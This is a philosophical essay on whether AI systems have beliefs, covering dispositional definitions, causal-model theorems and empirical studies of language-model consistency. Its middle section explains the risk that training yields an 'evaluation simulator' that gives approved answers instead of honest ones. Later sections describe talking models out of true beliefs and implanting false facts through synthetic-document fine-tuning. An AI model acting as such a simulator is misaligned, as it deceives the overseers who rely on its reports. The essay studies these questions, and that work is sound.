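The proposal has the same difficulty as Ryle's. Suppose a chess program leaves its queen where its opponent can take it. If the program's goal is to win, it presumably doesn't know that the queen is in danger. If its goal is to let a beginner win, it may know this. We can infer what the program knows from its behaviour only if we already know its goal. The programmer may be able to tell us a chess program's goal, but the goal of a program that acquired its behaviour through training is harder to establish.

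### The lender's estimate

The ethicist Winnie Ma and the machine-learning scientist Vincent Valton needed a definition of belief for a different reason. They wanted to know whether a program can wrong people by what it believes about them, for instance when it rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, compare a belief with a hard drive, which may contain metal platters or silicon chips but counts as a hard drive because of what it does for the computer. As a first attempt, they propose that the main mark of belief is this:

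*An agent that believes p is disposed to reason and act in ways that would be rationally consistent with p if p were true.*

This definition adds reasoning to Braithwaite's idea, as Price had recommended. Unlike the definitions by Stalnaker and Marcus, it does not mention desires, though what it is rational for an agent to do presumably depends on what the agent wants. Ma and Valton refer readers to Schwitzgebel, Brian Loar, Hannes Leitgeb and Aaron Zimmerman, but not to Levi and Morgenbesser, for discussions of what defines a belief.

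The definition faces the problem of stakes. Suppose a bank's program estimates that an applicant has a 5 per cent chance of failing to repay, and it approves a small loan but refuses a large one. For the small loan, it acts as if the applicant will repay, but for the large one it does not, like Ann with her two bets on the noon train.

Ma and Valton mainly discuss what they call predictive beliefs, whose content can include a probability. If the program believes that *there is a 5 per cent chance* of default, both decisions are consistent with that belief. This solves the problem of stakes, but it treats a credence as a belief about a probability, which Levi argued against with his example of the weather forecaster. Ma and Valton say they haven't settled the matter between themselves. One of them reports that people in machine learning often take beliefs to be probability distributions, and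 the other asks what those distributions are about. They also think their ethical argument would change little if programs had only "belief-like states".

### A map from changes to policies

A more exact treatment comes from work on how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, when it may know things that its developers don't. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A variable is *latent* for people who can't observe it directly. Neptune, for example, was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

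Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for features of the environment, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow into a square shows information the agent has when it decides.

Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question about the weather and a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and it chooses an answer. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the report doesn't include it. The reporter, and developers who have the same report, can only infer whether the sun was shining. The developers can't reward the reporter directly for being right about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

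A policy gives the reporter's answer, or the probabilities of its answers, for each report and question it may receive. An *intervention* is a change in how some part of the environment works. It may fix a variable at one value, as when a gauge jams, or change the variable's distribution. For example, temperatures may average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C where the developers trained the reporter, but 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C in a hotter country.

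Friedl and colleagues then define an agent as a map:

*Γ: interventions → policies*

Γ maps each possible change in the environment to the policy the agent would follow. An agent is *robustly capable* if that policy always earns the highest expected reward of any available policy.

Γ is a complete list of dispositions, although Friedl and colleagues don't describe it that way. Each entry has the form "if the environment changed in this way, and the agent received this report and this question, it would give this answer". Γ specifies every stimulus and response, which the word "fragile" leaves vague. Like the simple conditional analysis, Γ records only what the agent *would* do. The map for a thermostat with cut wires would therefore contain no response to a cold room, although McCarthy thought that such a thermostat still knew the room was cold.

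They represent an agent's beliefs by a second causal diagram, the agent's *subjective model*, which may differ from the true diagram of the environment. The map is not their definition of belief. They mention both dispositional and representational theories of belief without choosing between them, and they don't cite Levi and Morgenbesser. Connecting the map to the model therefore requires an argument.

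### The jammed wind gauge

Suppose the weather reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". Its reward depends on the actual weather, which the developers check using another station. Friedl and colleagues point out that a robustly capable reporter will stop repeating the gauge's reading and will base its answer on how often the wind blows or on what the other measurements suggest.

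A few assumptions that are not in their example show how much an observer can learn from this. Passing weather fronts (F) bring both rain (R) and wind (W), and the wind moves the gauge (G). The probability of any combination of these is then a product with one factor for each variable:

*P(F, R, W, G) = P(F) × P(R | F) × P(W | F) × P(G | W)*

When the gauge jams, something other than the wind fixes its reading, so its factor drops out:

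*P(F, R, W | do(G = "no wind")) = P(F) × P(R | F) × P(W | F)*

The expression "do" marks an intervention. The reading is no longer evidence about the wind, but the rain still is. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the wind blows on 90 per cent of rainy days and 30 per cent of dry ones. The table shows how three reporters answer when asked whether it is windy. All three know that the wind blows on 60 per cent of days overall.

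| What the reporter takes to be true | Gauge works and shows "no wind" | Gauge has jammed, rainy day | Gauge has jammed, dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wind moves the gauge and tends to come with rain** | Calm | Windy | Calm |
| **Wind moves the gauge and has no connection with rain** | Calm | Windy | Windy |
| **The gauge controls the wind** | Calm | Calm | Calm |

While the gauge works, all three reporters give the same answer. Once it jams, their answers differ because they have different views about what causes what. The last reporter has the bizarre view that gauges control the wind, but its answer follows from that view. If gauges did control the wind, a gauge stuck at "no wind" would produce a calm day.

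A program that only repeats the reading would also answer "calm" in all three columns. We could distinguish it from the reporter with the bizarre view by telling both that giant fans are blowing at the station while the gauge is still stuck. The reporter would say that it is windy, because it now knows that something other than the gauge is producing the wind, while the program would keep repeating "no wind".

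### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024) showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this kind of inference works in general. They proved that an observer who knows an agent's best policy under every intervention from a large class can almost always reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities for everything that influences the agent's reward.

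The answers in the table show only whether a reporter thinks wind is more likely than not. Richens and Everitt's proof obtains exact probabilities by mixing interventions. Imagine a machine that can still the wind without affecting the rain. The gauge has jammed, it is raining, and the reporter learns that there is a probability *q* that the machine is on. If *p* is its credence that a rainy day is normally windy, its credence that today is windy is (1 − *q*) × *p*. It therefore answers "windy" as long as this is above one half, and switches to "calm" when:

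*(1 − q) × p = 1/2*

An observer who raises *q* gradually and sees the switch at *q* = 4/9 can work out that *p* = 1/(2 × 5/9) = 0.9. Ramsey measured credence in a similar way, but he varied the stakes of a bet rather than the probability of a change in the world.

Real agents don't always choose the best policy. Richens and Everitt measure the shortfall as *regret*, the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the expected reward of the reporter's answer on a rainy day may be up to 0.1 below the best possible. A switch at *q* = 4/9 then shows only that *p* is between 0.81 and 0.99. In their general theorem, the error in the reconstructed probabilities also grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the observer may miss some weak causal connections.

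They conclude that any agent that does well enough under all these changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to find good policies under such changes.

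The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not change the part of the environment that determines its reward. A weather reporter meets this condition because its answers don't affect the weather. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan later extended the result to some agents that do affect their environment.
- The best policy must depend on what the environment is like. If a reporter earned the same reward for every answer, its answers would reveal nothing.
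- The environment must not be one of a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, a variable might change how widely some outcome varies without changing its average, and so never affect which choice is best.

One objection is that real agents, unlike the reporter who learns about the gauge, seldom learn exactly what has changed. Richens and Everitt answer that knowing about the change makes the task easier, so whatever an agent must know to cope with changes it has been told about, it must also know to cope with changes it hasn't been told about.

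The meaning of "must have learned a causal model" is less clear. Richens and Everitt say that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to the model, so an observer could work out the same things from either one. This doesn't imply that the agent contains a diagram or consults one. But the equivalence helps defenders of the dispositional thesis answer critics who complained that no list of acts describes what everyone with a given belief will do, since people want different things. Here, if we hold the reward fixed, a long enough list of dispositions determines a single model of the world.

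The theorem applies directly only to agents whose model is nearly right, because an agent with seriously false beliefs would do badly under some changes. But the reasoning can extend to mistaken agents. The reporter who thinks that gauges control the wind chooses answers that would be best if that belief were true, so an observer could reconstruct its false model in the same way. The observer would have to know that the reporter is trying to give correct answers, just as the theorem takes the agent's goal as given.

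### Honest answers and approved answers

Friedl and colleagues don't take the goal as given. They distinguish two ways in which an answer can be good:

*An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's subjective model, given what the agent observes.*

A football referee who can't see whether a player is offside may rely on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If they make a mistake and he repeats it, his decision is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them. When he overrules them, his decision is wrong but still honest, even though he had the information he needed to get it right.

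Under this definition, an honest reporter gives its best guess. Suppose a reporter's credences are 0.4 for sunshine, 0.35 for fog and 0.25 for rain. Its honest answer is "sunshine", even though it thinks the sun is probably not shining. Levi would not count that answer as reporting a full belief, and it would be misleading in ordinary conversation. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that someone asking about the weather may want something else, such as a credence, and that their definition would then have to change.

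An agent that wants to be right does best by giving its honest answer. If the agent is capable enough, and its observations are enough to settle the question, its honest answers will also be true. Friedl and colleagues rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem for this second result, since it guarantees that a highly capable agent's model is close to the truth. It therefore seems that developers could produce an honest agent by rewarding true answers.

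The difficulty is that someone has to decide which answers are true. In another of their examples, an engineer marks an AI system's judgements about whether code is correct. The system might learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer will think. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does the second an *evaluation simulator*. Like Olga, who attended rallies for a leader she feared, it may believe one thing and say another because of how others will respond.

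| | Training code with an obvious bug | New code with a bug the engineer misses |
|---|---|---|
| **What the engineer thinks** | Incorrect | Correct |
| **Honest agent that finds both bugs** | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
| **Evaluation simulator that finds both bugs** | "Incorrect" | "Correct" |

The two agents have the same beliefs about both pieces of code and give the same answer in training, but they have different goals.

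Statisticians have designed scoring rules under which a forecaster expects the highest reward if she states her actual credences. But someone has to know the outcome to apply such a rule, and developers often don't when the variable is latent for them. Friedl and colleagues add that the developers want an agent that stays honest after training, when it is no longer rewarded for each answer.

### The impossibility theorem

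Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect marking during training doesn't remove the problem. In slightly simplified form, their theorem is:

*Suppose that the training reward follows the evaluator's best guess, that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions, and that it would make some in other conditions. If the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.*

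A method is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two possible goals. One is to give the answer that is most likely to be true, and the other is to match the evaluator's answer.
2. In the training conditions, the evaluator is always right. The two goals therefore recommend exactly the same policies there.
3. In some other condition, the evaluator makes a mistake. An agent that matches the evaluator's answer there does very badly by the standard of truth.
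4. Consider an agent with a correct model of the world that always aims to match the evaluator. It performs perfectly in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. In the other condition, it gives an answer that it takes to be false.

This proof requires only that such an agent be possible, so it doesn't need Richens and Everitt's theorem. It relies mostly on the assumption of indifference, because if training could produce any agent with a perfect record, it could produce a dishonest one. The theorem gives no probability for that outcome. Perhaps honest agents are simpler and ordinary training methods usually produce them, but developers would need a reason to believe this other than the agent's record in training.

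Adding harder cases to the training doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the developers include code with bugs that the engineer misses, so she marks some false answers as correct. According to another of Friedl and colleagues' theorems, if the agent can learn to predict such mistakes, every agent that earns the highest reward is an evaluation simulator, so the harder cases would make dishonesty certain when before it was only a risk.

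For someone trying to infer beliefs from behaviour, the theorem is a precise version of the problem with Ryle's analysis. The simulator has found the bug but calls the new code correct because it wants the engineer's approval. An observer who assumes the simulator is honest will conclude that it missed the bug. She is wrong about its belief because she is wrong about its goal, and nothing it did in training could have revealed her mistake.

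The complete map Γ would show the difference, since it includes the conditions in which the engineer makes mistakes. But even the complete map needs interpretation, because the simulator's answers also fit an agent that tries to tell the truth but takes "correct" to mean "what the engineer would approve". Friedl and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and use words for them in the same way. They call this assumption a limitation, but without it the agent's dispositions don't determine what its answers are about.

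In practice, an observer has only part of the map. As with Levi's coins, no series of trials guarantees the right conclusion, but a well-designed one can justify it. Repeating the training trials can't distinguish the simulator from an honest agent, because both would pass them all. Researchers could instead plant bugs that they know about and the engineer doesn't. If the agent still calls the code correct, it has either missed the bugs or put the engineer's approval first. If it reports them, it isn't simulating the engineer, but it may be simulating the researchers.

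The theorem covers only training methods that depend on what the agent does. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future methods might also use evidence about what happens inside the agent. Levi and Morgenbesser expected inquirers to find whatever "believes" stands for there.

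## Do language models behave as if they had beliefs?

Nobody knows everything a real system would do under every change in its environment, so researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can test only a sample of cases. They ask a model about the same thing in several ways and check whether its answers fit together as one believer's would.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, begin from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough. They test on a large scale whether a single hidden number for each case, read as a degree of belief, predicts what a model will do about that case.

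### One number behind sixteen answers

They used three settings. In one, the model reads a short profile of a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The unknown fact is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown fact is whether the average result was higher in Condition A than in Condition B.

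Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each setting and made 16 separate requests about every case. For the kidney patients, the requests were these:

| Kind of request | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| **Five-way judgement** | 2 | Choose an answer from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or choose one of five ranges of probability |
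| **Plain decision** | 1 | Recommend screening the patient or not |
| **Threshold** | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent |
| **Bet** | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |
| **Costs** | 4 | Screen or not, if missing a sick patient is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy one |

With matching numbers, the last three kinds of request call for the same decisions. By the same arithmetic as Ann's bets on her train, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 20 per cent. An agent that wants the best average result should therefore accept that bet for the same patients it would screen if told to use a 20 per cent threshold, or if told that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. These requests also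 specify what the model should aim for, which removes much of Ryle's difficulty in telling beliefs from desires, although a model may not follow its instructions.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder suppose that there is a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. The higher *z* is, the more the model leans towards thinking that the patient is ill or the player is a werewolf. They connect *z* to each yes-or-no request by a formula:

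*logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × logit(z)*

Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) is the probability that the model takes the action, such as screening the patient, given *z*. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). It is 0 when *z* is one half, positive above that and negative below. α reflects how readily the model acts in general, and β reflects how sharply its choices depend on *z*. Both can differ between requests, but β must be positive so that a higher *z* always makes the action more likely.

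Suppose that α is −2 and β is 2 for the plain decision about screening. The model is equally likely to screen or not when the right-hand side is 0, which happens when logit(*z*) is 1 and *z* is about 0.73. If *z* is 0.9, logit(*z*) is about 2.2 and the right-hand side is about 2.4, so the chance of screening is about 0.92. If *z* is 0.6, the chance is only about 0.23. With an α of −10 and a β of 10, the threshold would still be 0.73, but the model would almost always screen at 0.9 and almost never at 0.6.

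The formula for the stated probability is different. It treats the model's figure as scattered around *z*, which puts *z* on the ordinary probability scale. The five-way judgements follow a rule much like the one for decisions.

These restrictions matter because a single number can have infinitely many digits, so it could encode any behaviour if the formulas were flexible enough. The test can fail because the chance of acting must rise steadily with *z*. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the sixteen answers are independent given *z*, meaning that nothing else about the case connects them. They take their requirements from Khurram Yamin and colleagues, who showed in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) what must be true of an agent's beliefs if it roughly maximises expected utility.

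### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some of the cases and tested them on the 20 per cent they had set aside. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three probability judgements alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

They scored the predictions with the concordance index and R². The concordance index measures how often the predictions correctly order two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the model's answers that the predictions account for.

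They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Scores broadly rose with the models' general ability. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60 and 90 per cent, while less capable models scored much lower. The less capable models acted more often when *z* was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The most capable came closer to a rule of acting whenever *z* passed a threshold, as in the illustration with a β of 10. Adding another hidden number or allowing more complicated curves did not improve the predictions.

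A harder test was to predict answers to kinds of request that the formulas had never been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used the threshold τ that each set of instructions implies:

*logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]*

The formula uses the same α and β for thresholds, bets and costs, so the researchers could fit it to a model's answers about thresholds and costs and then predict which bets the model would accept. They also fitted it in two settings and predicted decisions in the third, then predicted decisions where both the framing and the setting were new. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, with R² between about 0.6 and 0.8, but became much worse for weaker ones.

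The hidden number is close to what Levi and Morgenbesser meant by a place-holder, though Smolin and Wilder don't cite them. It stands for a condition of the model that nobody has specified, and it occurs in sixteen different laws, just as Maya's belief about rain helps to explain both her umbrella and her washing. For strong models, the success of the predictions supports but doesn't prove the assumption that the same or similar conditions underlie all of these laws. Every request includes the same patient's age and medical history, so the model might work out the risk afresh each time, in different ways that happen to agree.

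The laws here are also probabilistic. Persson wanted to allow for dispositions weaker than a sure-fire disposition but stronger than a mere ability, and a formula of this kind is one way to describe them exactly.

For the best models, simply asking how likely something is works nearly as well as using all the other answers together. The stated probability alone retained over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from those answers. For weak models, it was a much poorer guide.

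A measure that predicts a model's choices well may still not match its instructions. Smolin and Wilder worked out the value of *z* at which models switched choices and compared it with the threshold in the request. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the requested threshold. Weaker models were further off, and their thresholds depended on the wording. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the same action under equivalent instructions. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since an agent that dislikes risk might do the same. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. Such a model would be like someone who can tell which of two parcels is heavier but not what either weighs.

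The study covers only single decisions about facts with two possible values, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that beliefs may predict behaviour less well in other tasks. They also concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Whatever functions as belief in a model, they add, may work quite differently from human belief.

The test also does not show that a model's answers are honest. An evaluation simulator, which gives the answers that an evaluator would approve, might answer all sixteen requests according to what it expects a doctor to think. Its answers would be just as consistent with one another, but *z* would measure its estimate of the doctor's opinion.

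### Betting against a forecast

In an earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement between what models state and what they do. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured a model's confidence in up to three ways: by asking it for a figure, by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible words of its answer, and by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gave the same answer. They then put the model in a situation where its confidence should affect what it did.

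One situation was a betting market. In a warm-up, each model had 100 dollars to bet on a fair coin, and the market probability of heads was 0.25. A winning bet on heads at that price returns four times the stake, so betting everything on heads yields the most money on average. Six of the seven models always chose the correct side.

Pal and colleagues then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least 100 billion dollars in 2027. After measuring each model's confidence, they showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its own confidence favoured, and for the GPT models the share was often below half.

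The reversals are hard to explain as reasonable responses to the new information in the market's probability. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the market's probability is 0.8. The model should bet against the event, because the market price is too high by the model's estimate. If it moves its estimate halfway towards the market's, to 0.7, it should still bet against the event. A more likely explanation is that the model mistakenly bets on whatever seems likely to happen and ignores the price. The coin would not have revealed that mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. A model that made it would have misunderstood betting, but it could still have a belief about the event.

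Pal and colleagues had each model bet under two goals, and the sides it chose under one goal had a correlation of around 90 per cent with those it chose under the other. Something steady was therefore guiding the bets, even if it wasn't the model's measured confidence.

In another situation, the models answered trivia questions with instructions to use a search tool only if they were unsure, and to treat the tool as reliable. Since "unsure" has no exact meaning, Pal and colleagues checked only whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose. On a scale where +1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no relationship, most models scored above 0 but well below 1. Some scored about 0, including Mistral when it had stated its confidence as a number.

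Pal and colleagues also challenged answers by telling the model it was wrong. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. Most models did so to a moderate degree, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did it best. Asking the open models to state their confidence at the end of each answer raised their consistency by about 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated questions, but hardly at all when they measured it from word probabilities.

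Well-calibrated models didn't necessarily act consistently. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Across the experiments, how consistently a model acted had an average correlation of only 0.17 with its calibration, compared with 0.51 with its performance on the task.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are partly right. The measures of confidence may miss the state that the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. The first explanation has some support, because average consistency was 0.61 when confidence was measured by repeating questions and 0.36 when the models stated it as a figure, so at least one measure must be missing something.

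Smolin and Wilder infer *z* from many answers, so they don't rely on any one measure. They also let each request have its own threshold, so they count a model that always demands unusually good odds as predictable, whereas Pal and colleagues would count many of its choices as errors. The strongest models in the later study are more recent, so the gap may have narrowed, but Smolin and Wilder did not repeat the market, search or challenge experiments. Greater ability may not be enough to close the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

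### Probabilities that don't add up

A person's credences can conflict even before she acts on them. Suppose she gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, and will pay those prices for two tickets, one that returns 1 if it rains and one that returns 1 if it doesn't. She pays 1.10 in total and gets back 1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

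In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models. They tested whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 1, whether the same event received the same probability under different descriptions, and whether a narrower event ever received a higher probability than a broader one. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95 per cent on a review site than at least 90.

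When asked about related events in separate conversations, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the tests. When asked about the same events within one conversation, the models broke the rules much less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 per cent of the tests and Gemma 4 31B in only one test out of 30. The models could evidently apply the rules when the conversation included their earlier answers.

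Credences should also change in the right way when evidence arrives. Imagine a guessing game in which the answer is equally likely to be an otter or a cat, and the player learns that the animal swims regularly. If she thinks that this is certain for an otter and has a probability of 0.25 for a cat, Bayes' theorem gives her new credence in an otter:

*(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8*

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied whether models update their credences by Bayes' theorem. Filbry and colleagues report that Chen's team asked models for their initial credences in four hypotheses and for the probability of the evidence under each, combined these by the theorem, and compared the results with the models' later credences. Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to produce a learned rule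 of thumb, which often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities don't describe the world accurately. A player who wrongly thinks that cats love swimming may guess better by departing from Bayes' theorem than by applying it to that mistaken belief.

Whether language models behave as if they had beliefs depends largely on whether they can reason in writing before they answer. Filbry and colleagues had models play twenty questions with animals as the answers. Without written reasoning, the models' credences soon diverged from what their own probabilities implied, but with it, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In an artificial protein classification task, where the correct probabilities followed from information in the prompt, reasoning models calculated them almost exactly.

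Larger and more capable models also seem to update their beliefs better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models that had been through only the first stage of training, they followed the theorem more closely. But updating may get worse over a long exchange. In the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the models' updating became less Bayesian as play went on. In the early rounds, their internal states followed the theorem much better than their stated beliefs did.

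People also break the rules of probability, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* distinguishes coherence between beliefs and actions from coherence among the beliefs themselves. A decision-maker may act faithfully on her beliefs even if they don't form a proper probability distribution. Levi would say that she has failed to live up to her commitments and should correct herself. The models did better when they could see their earlier answers, as someone with such commitments would. But it isn't obvious that a model is bound by the same commitment in two separate conversations.

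### Talking a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

Some human beliefs are much harder to give up than others. A woman who hears that her friend has left Germany will usually accept it. To give up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, she would have to rethink counting, measurement and everything that relies on them. If someone gave her a clever argument against it, she would probably conclude that the argument was wrong, even if she couldn't find the mistake.

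In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for this kind of protection in language models. They chose five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regarded the one about Madrid as the least central, because fewer other beliefs depend on it.

Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model without giving any evidence about the statement. They argued that the model couldn't know anything because it had learned from data it couldn't check. They appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. They counted the model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

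All eight models tested in autumn 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. In February 2026, the researchers tested eight successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted appeals to friendship and explained why, but they too gave way under longer arguments. Typically a model conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, accepted that this applied to the proposition in question, and then withdrew its support for the proposition.

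Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that none of the five propositions was a core belief for these models under the conditions they tested. They ran five conversations for each model and proposition and counted one failure as enough to rule out a core belief, so a model that held firm in four of the five counts the same as one that never did. They also didn't compare the five propositions with trivial ones, so the models might still abandon a claim about arithmetic less readily than one about the population of a small town, and they didn't try the same arguments on people.

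It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only what they said. One prompt told the model to state without caveats that the proposition was false. A model that complies may resemble Olga, who went to rallies for a leader she feared. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers but acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described how ships and the horizon would look on a flat Earth. A believer might give that description, but someone asked only to imagine a flat Earth could give it too.

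Giving the model a different task in the same conversation would be more informative. For example, if a model has just agreed that the Earth is flat, a researcher could ask it to plan the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it plans a route over a globe, it is still relying on the belief that the Earth is round, despite having agreed otherwise. This test would apply Smolin and Wilder's approach of inferring a belief from several different responses.

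Levi allowed suspending judgement for the sake of a promising rival theory, so it is not always a fault either. But a request to prove one's friendship is no reason to think a rival theory is promising.

### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also try to give a model a new belief. In one method, synthetic document fine-tuning, they use a language model to generate many documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if a false claim were true. They then train the model they want to change on these documents.

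*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested which features of the documents make this work. The experimenters started with documents that contradicted one another, supported the false claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of being artificial, such as "[Name Here]" in place of a name. They then had Claude improve different features. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly mattered most, while making them realistic mattered much less. The apparent credibility of the sources had little effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, mainly in tests that used technical language themselves.

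Vera studied accident records before she decided that flying was safe, and an inquirer like her would care a great deal about who had written them. A model that becomes equally convinced whatever the source seems closer to Carl, whose mind was changed by a hypnotist.

A model can also be given a false fact in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares this method with training the model on the fact. The experimenters trained models to treat facts stated in a marked part of the prompt as true. They used 200 to 500 training documents per fact, each placed after a statement of the relevant fact in that part of the prompt. For comparison, they trained 25 other models on one false fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact and no statement of it in the prompt.

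Learning to accept marked facts worked better than an ordinary prompt, but models that learned this way were easier to argue out of the resulting beliefs over several turns than the 25 specially trained models were. This is some evidence that the special training gave the 25 models more than a habit of repeating a sentence. Such a habit would cover only questions close to the documents, whereas a belief should also affect how a model responds to objections and what it concludes about other matters. However, the models that Sokol and colleagues tested could be argued out of saying that the Earth is round, even though ordinary training had given them far more text in favour of it. Resistance to argument therefore comes in degrees, and it would be arbitrary to require a fixed amount of it for belief.

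### Whose belief is it?

A company can run thousands of conversations with the same model at once. They all use the same weights, the numbers set during training, but each has its own text. So someone who asks what "the model" believes may mean the weights alone, or the weights together with the text of one conversation. Philosophers have also suggested a third candidate, the persona that a model takes on.

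Smolin and Wilder tested the first two by branching conversations. They asked a model to reason about a case, such as how likely a certain player was to be a werewolf, without giving a number. They did this five times per case, then asked five separate times for a probability after each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers in each setting for each of the two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

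The reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a case. On this scale, 0% would mean that answers following the same reasoning were no more alike than other answers about the case, and 100% would mean that they were identical.

They then made all sixteen requests after each piece of reasoning, this time with 20 pieces per case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another, which suggests that beliefs tend to be similar across conversations with the same model. But answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better.

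People also reach different conclusions when they think about a problem on different days. But a person usually remembers her last conclusion and starts from there, whereas a model starts each new conversation from its weights alone unless someone supplies the earlier text. There may therefore be no single answer to whether the model thinks a player is a werewolf. One conversation may lean towards yes and another towards no, with nothing to show which one reflects what the model thinks. It is more reasonable to expect a single answer about whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, because training gives every conversation the same starting point. In the study by Sokol and colleagues, the model began each new conversation by rejecting the false statement, whatever it had ended up saying in the previous one.

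The Dutch books support the same conclusion. Filbry and colleagues suggest that a model's forecasts conflict across conversations because the conversations share no lasting representation. Within one conversation, the model can use its earlier answers.

But even within one conversation, a model may not keep a belief steady unless the belief is stated in the text. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models had to choose a secret target and answer yes or no to a user's guesses. A person playing this game picks a target and keeps it in mind, but the models' targets shifted from turn to turn. A model that could make private notes might do better, but it would then be relying on notes where a person relies on memory.

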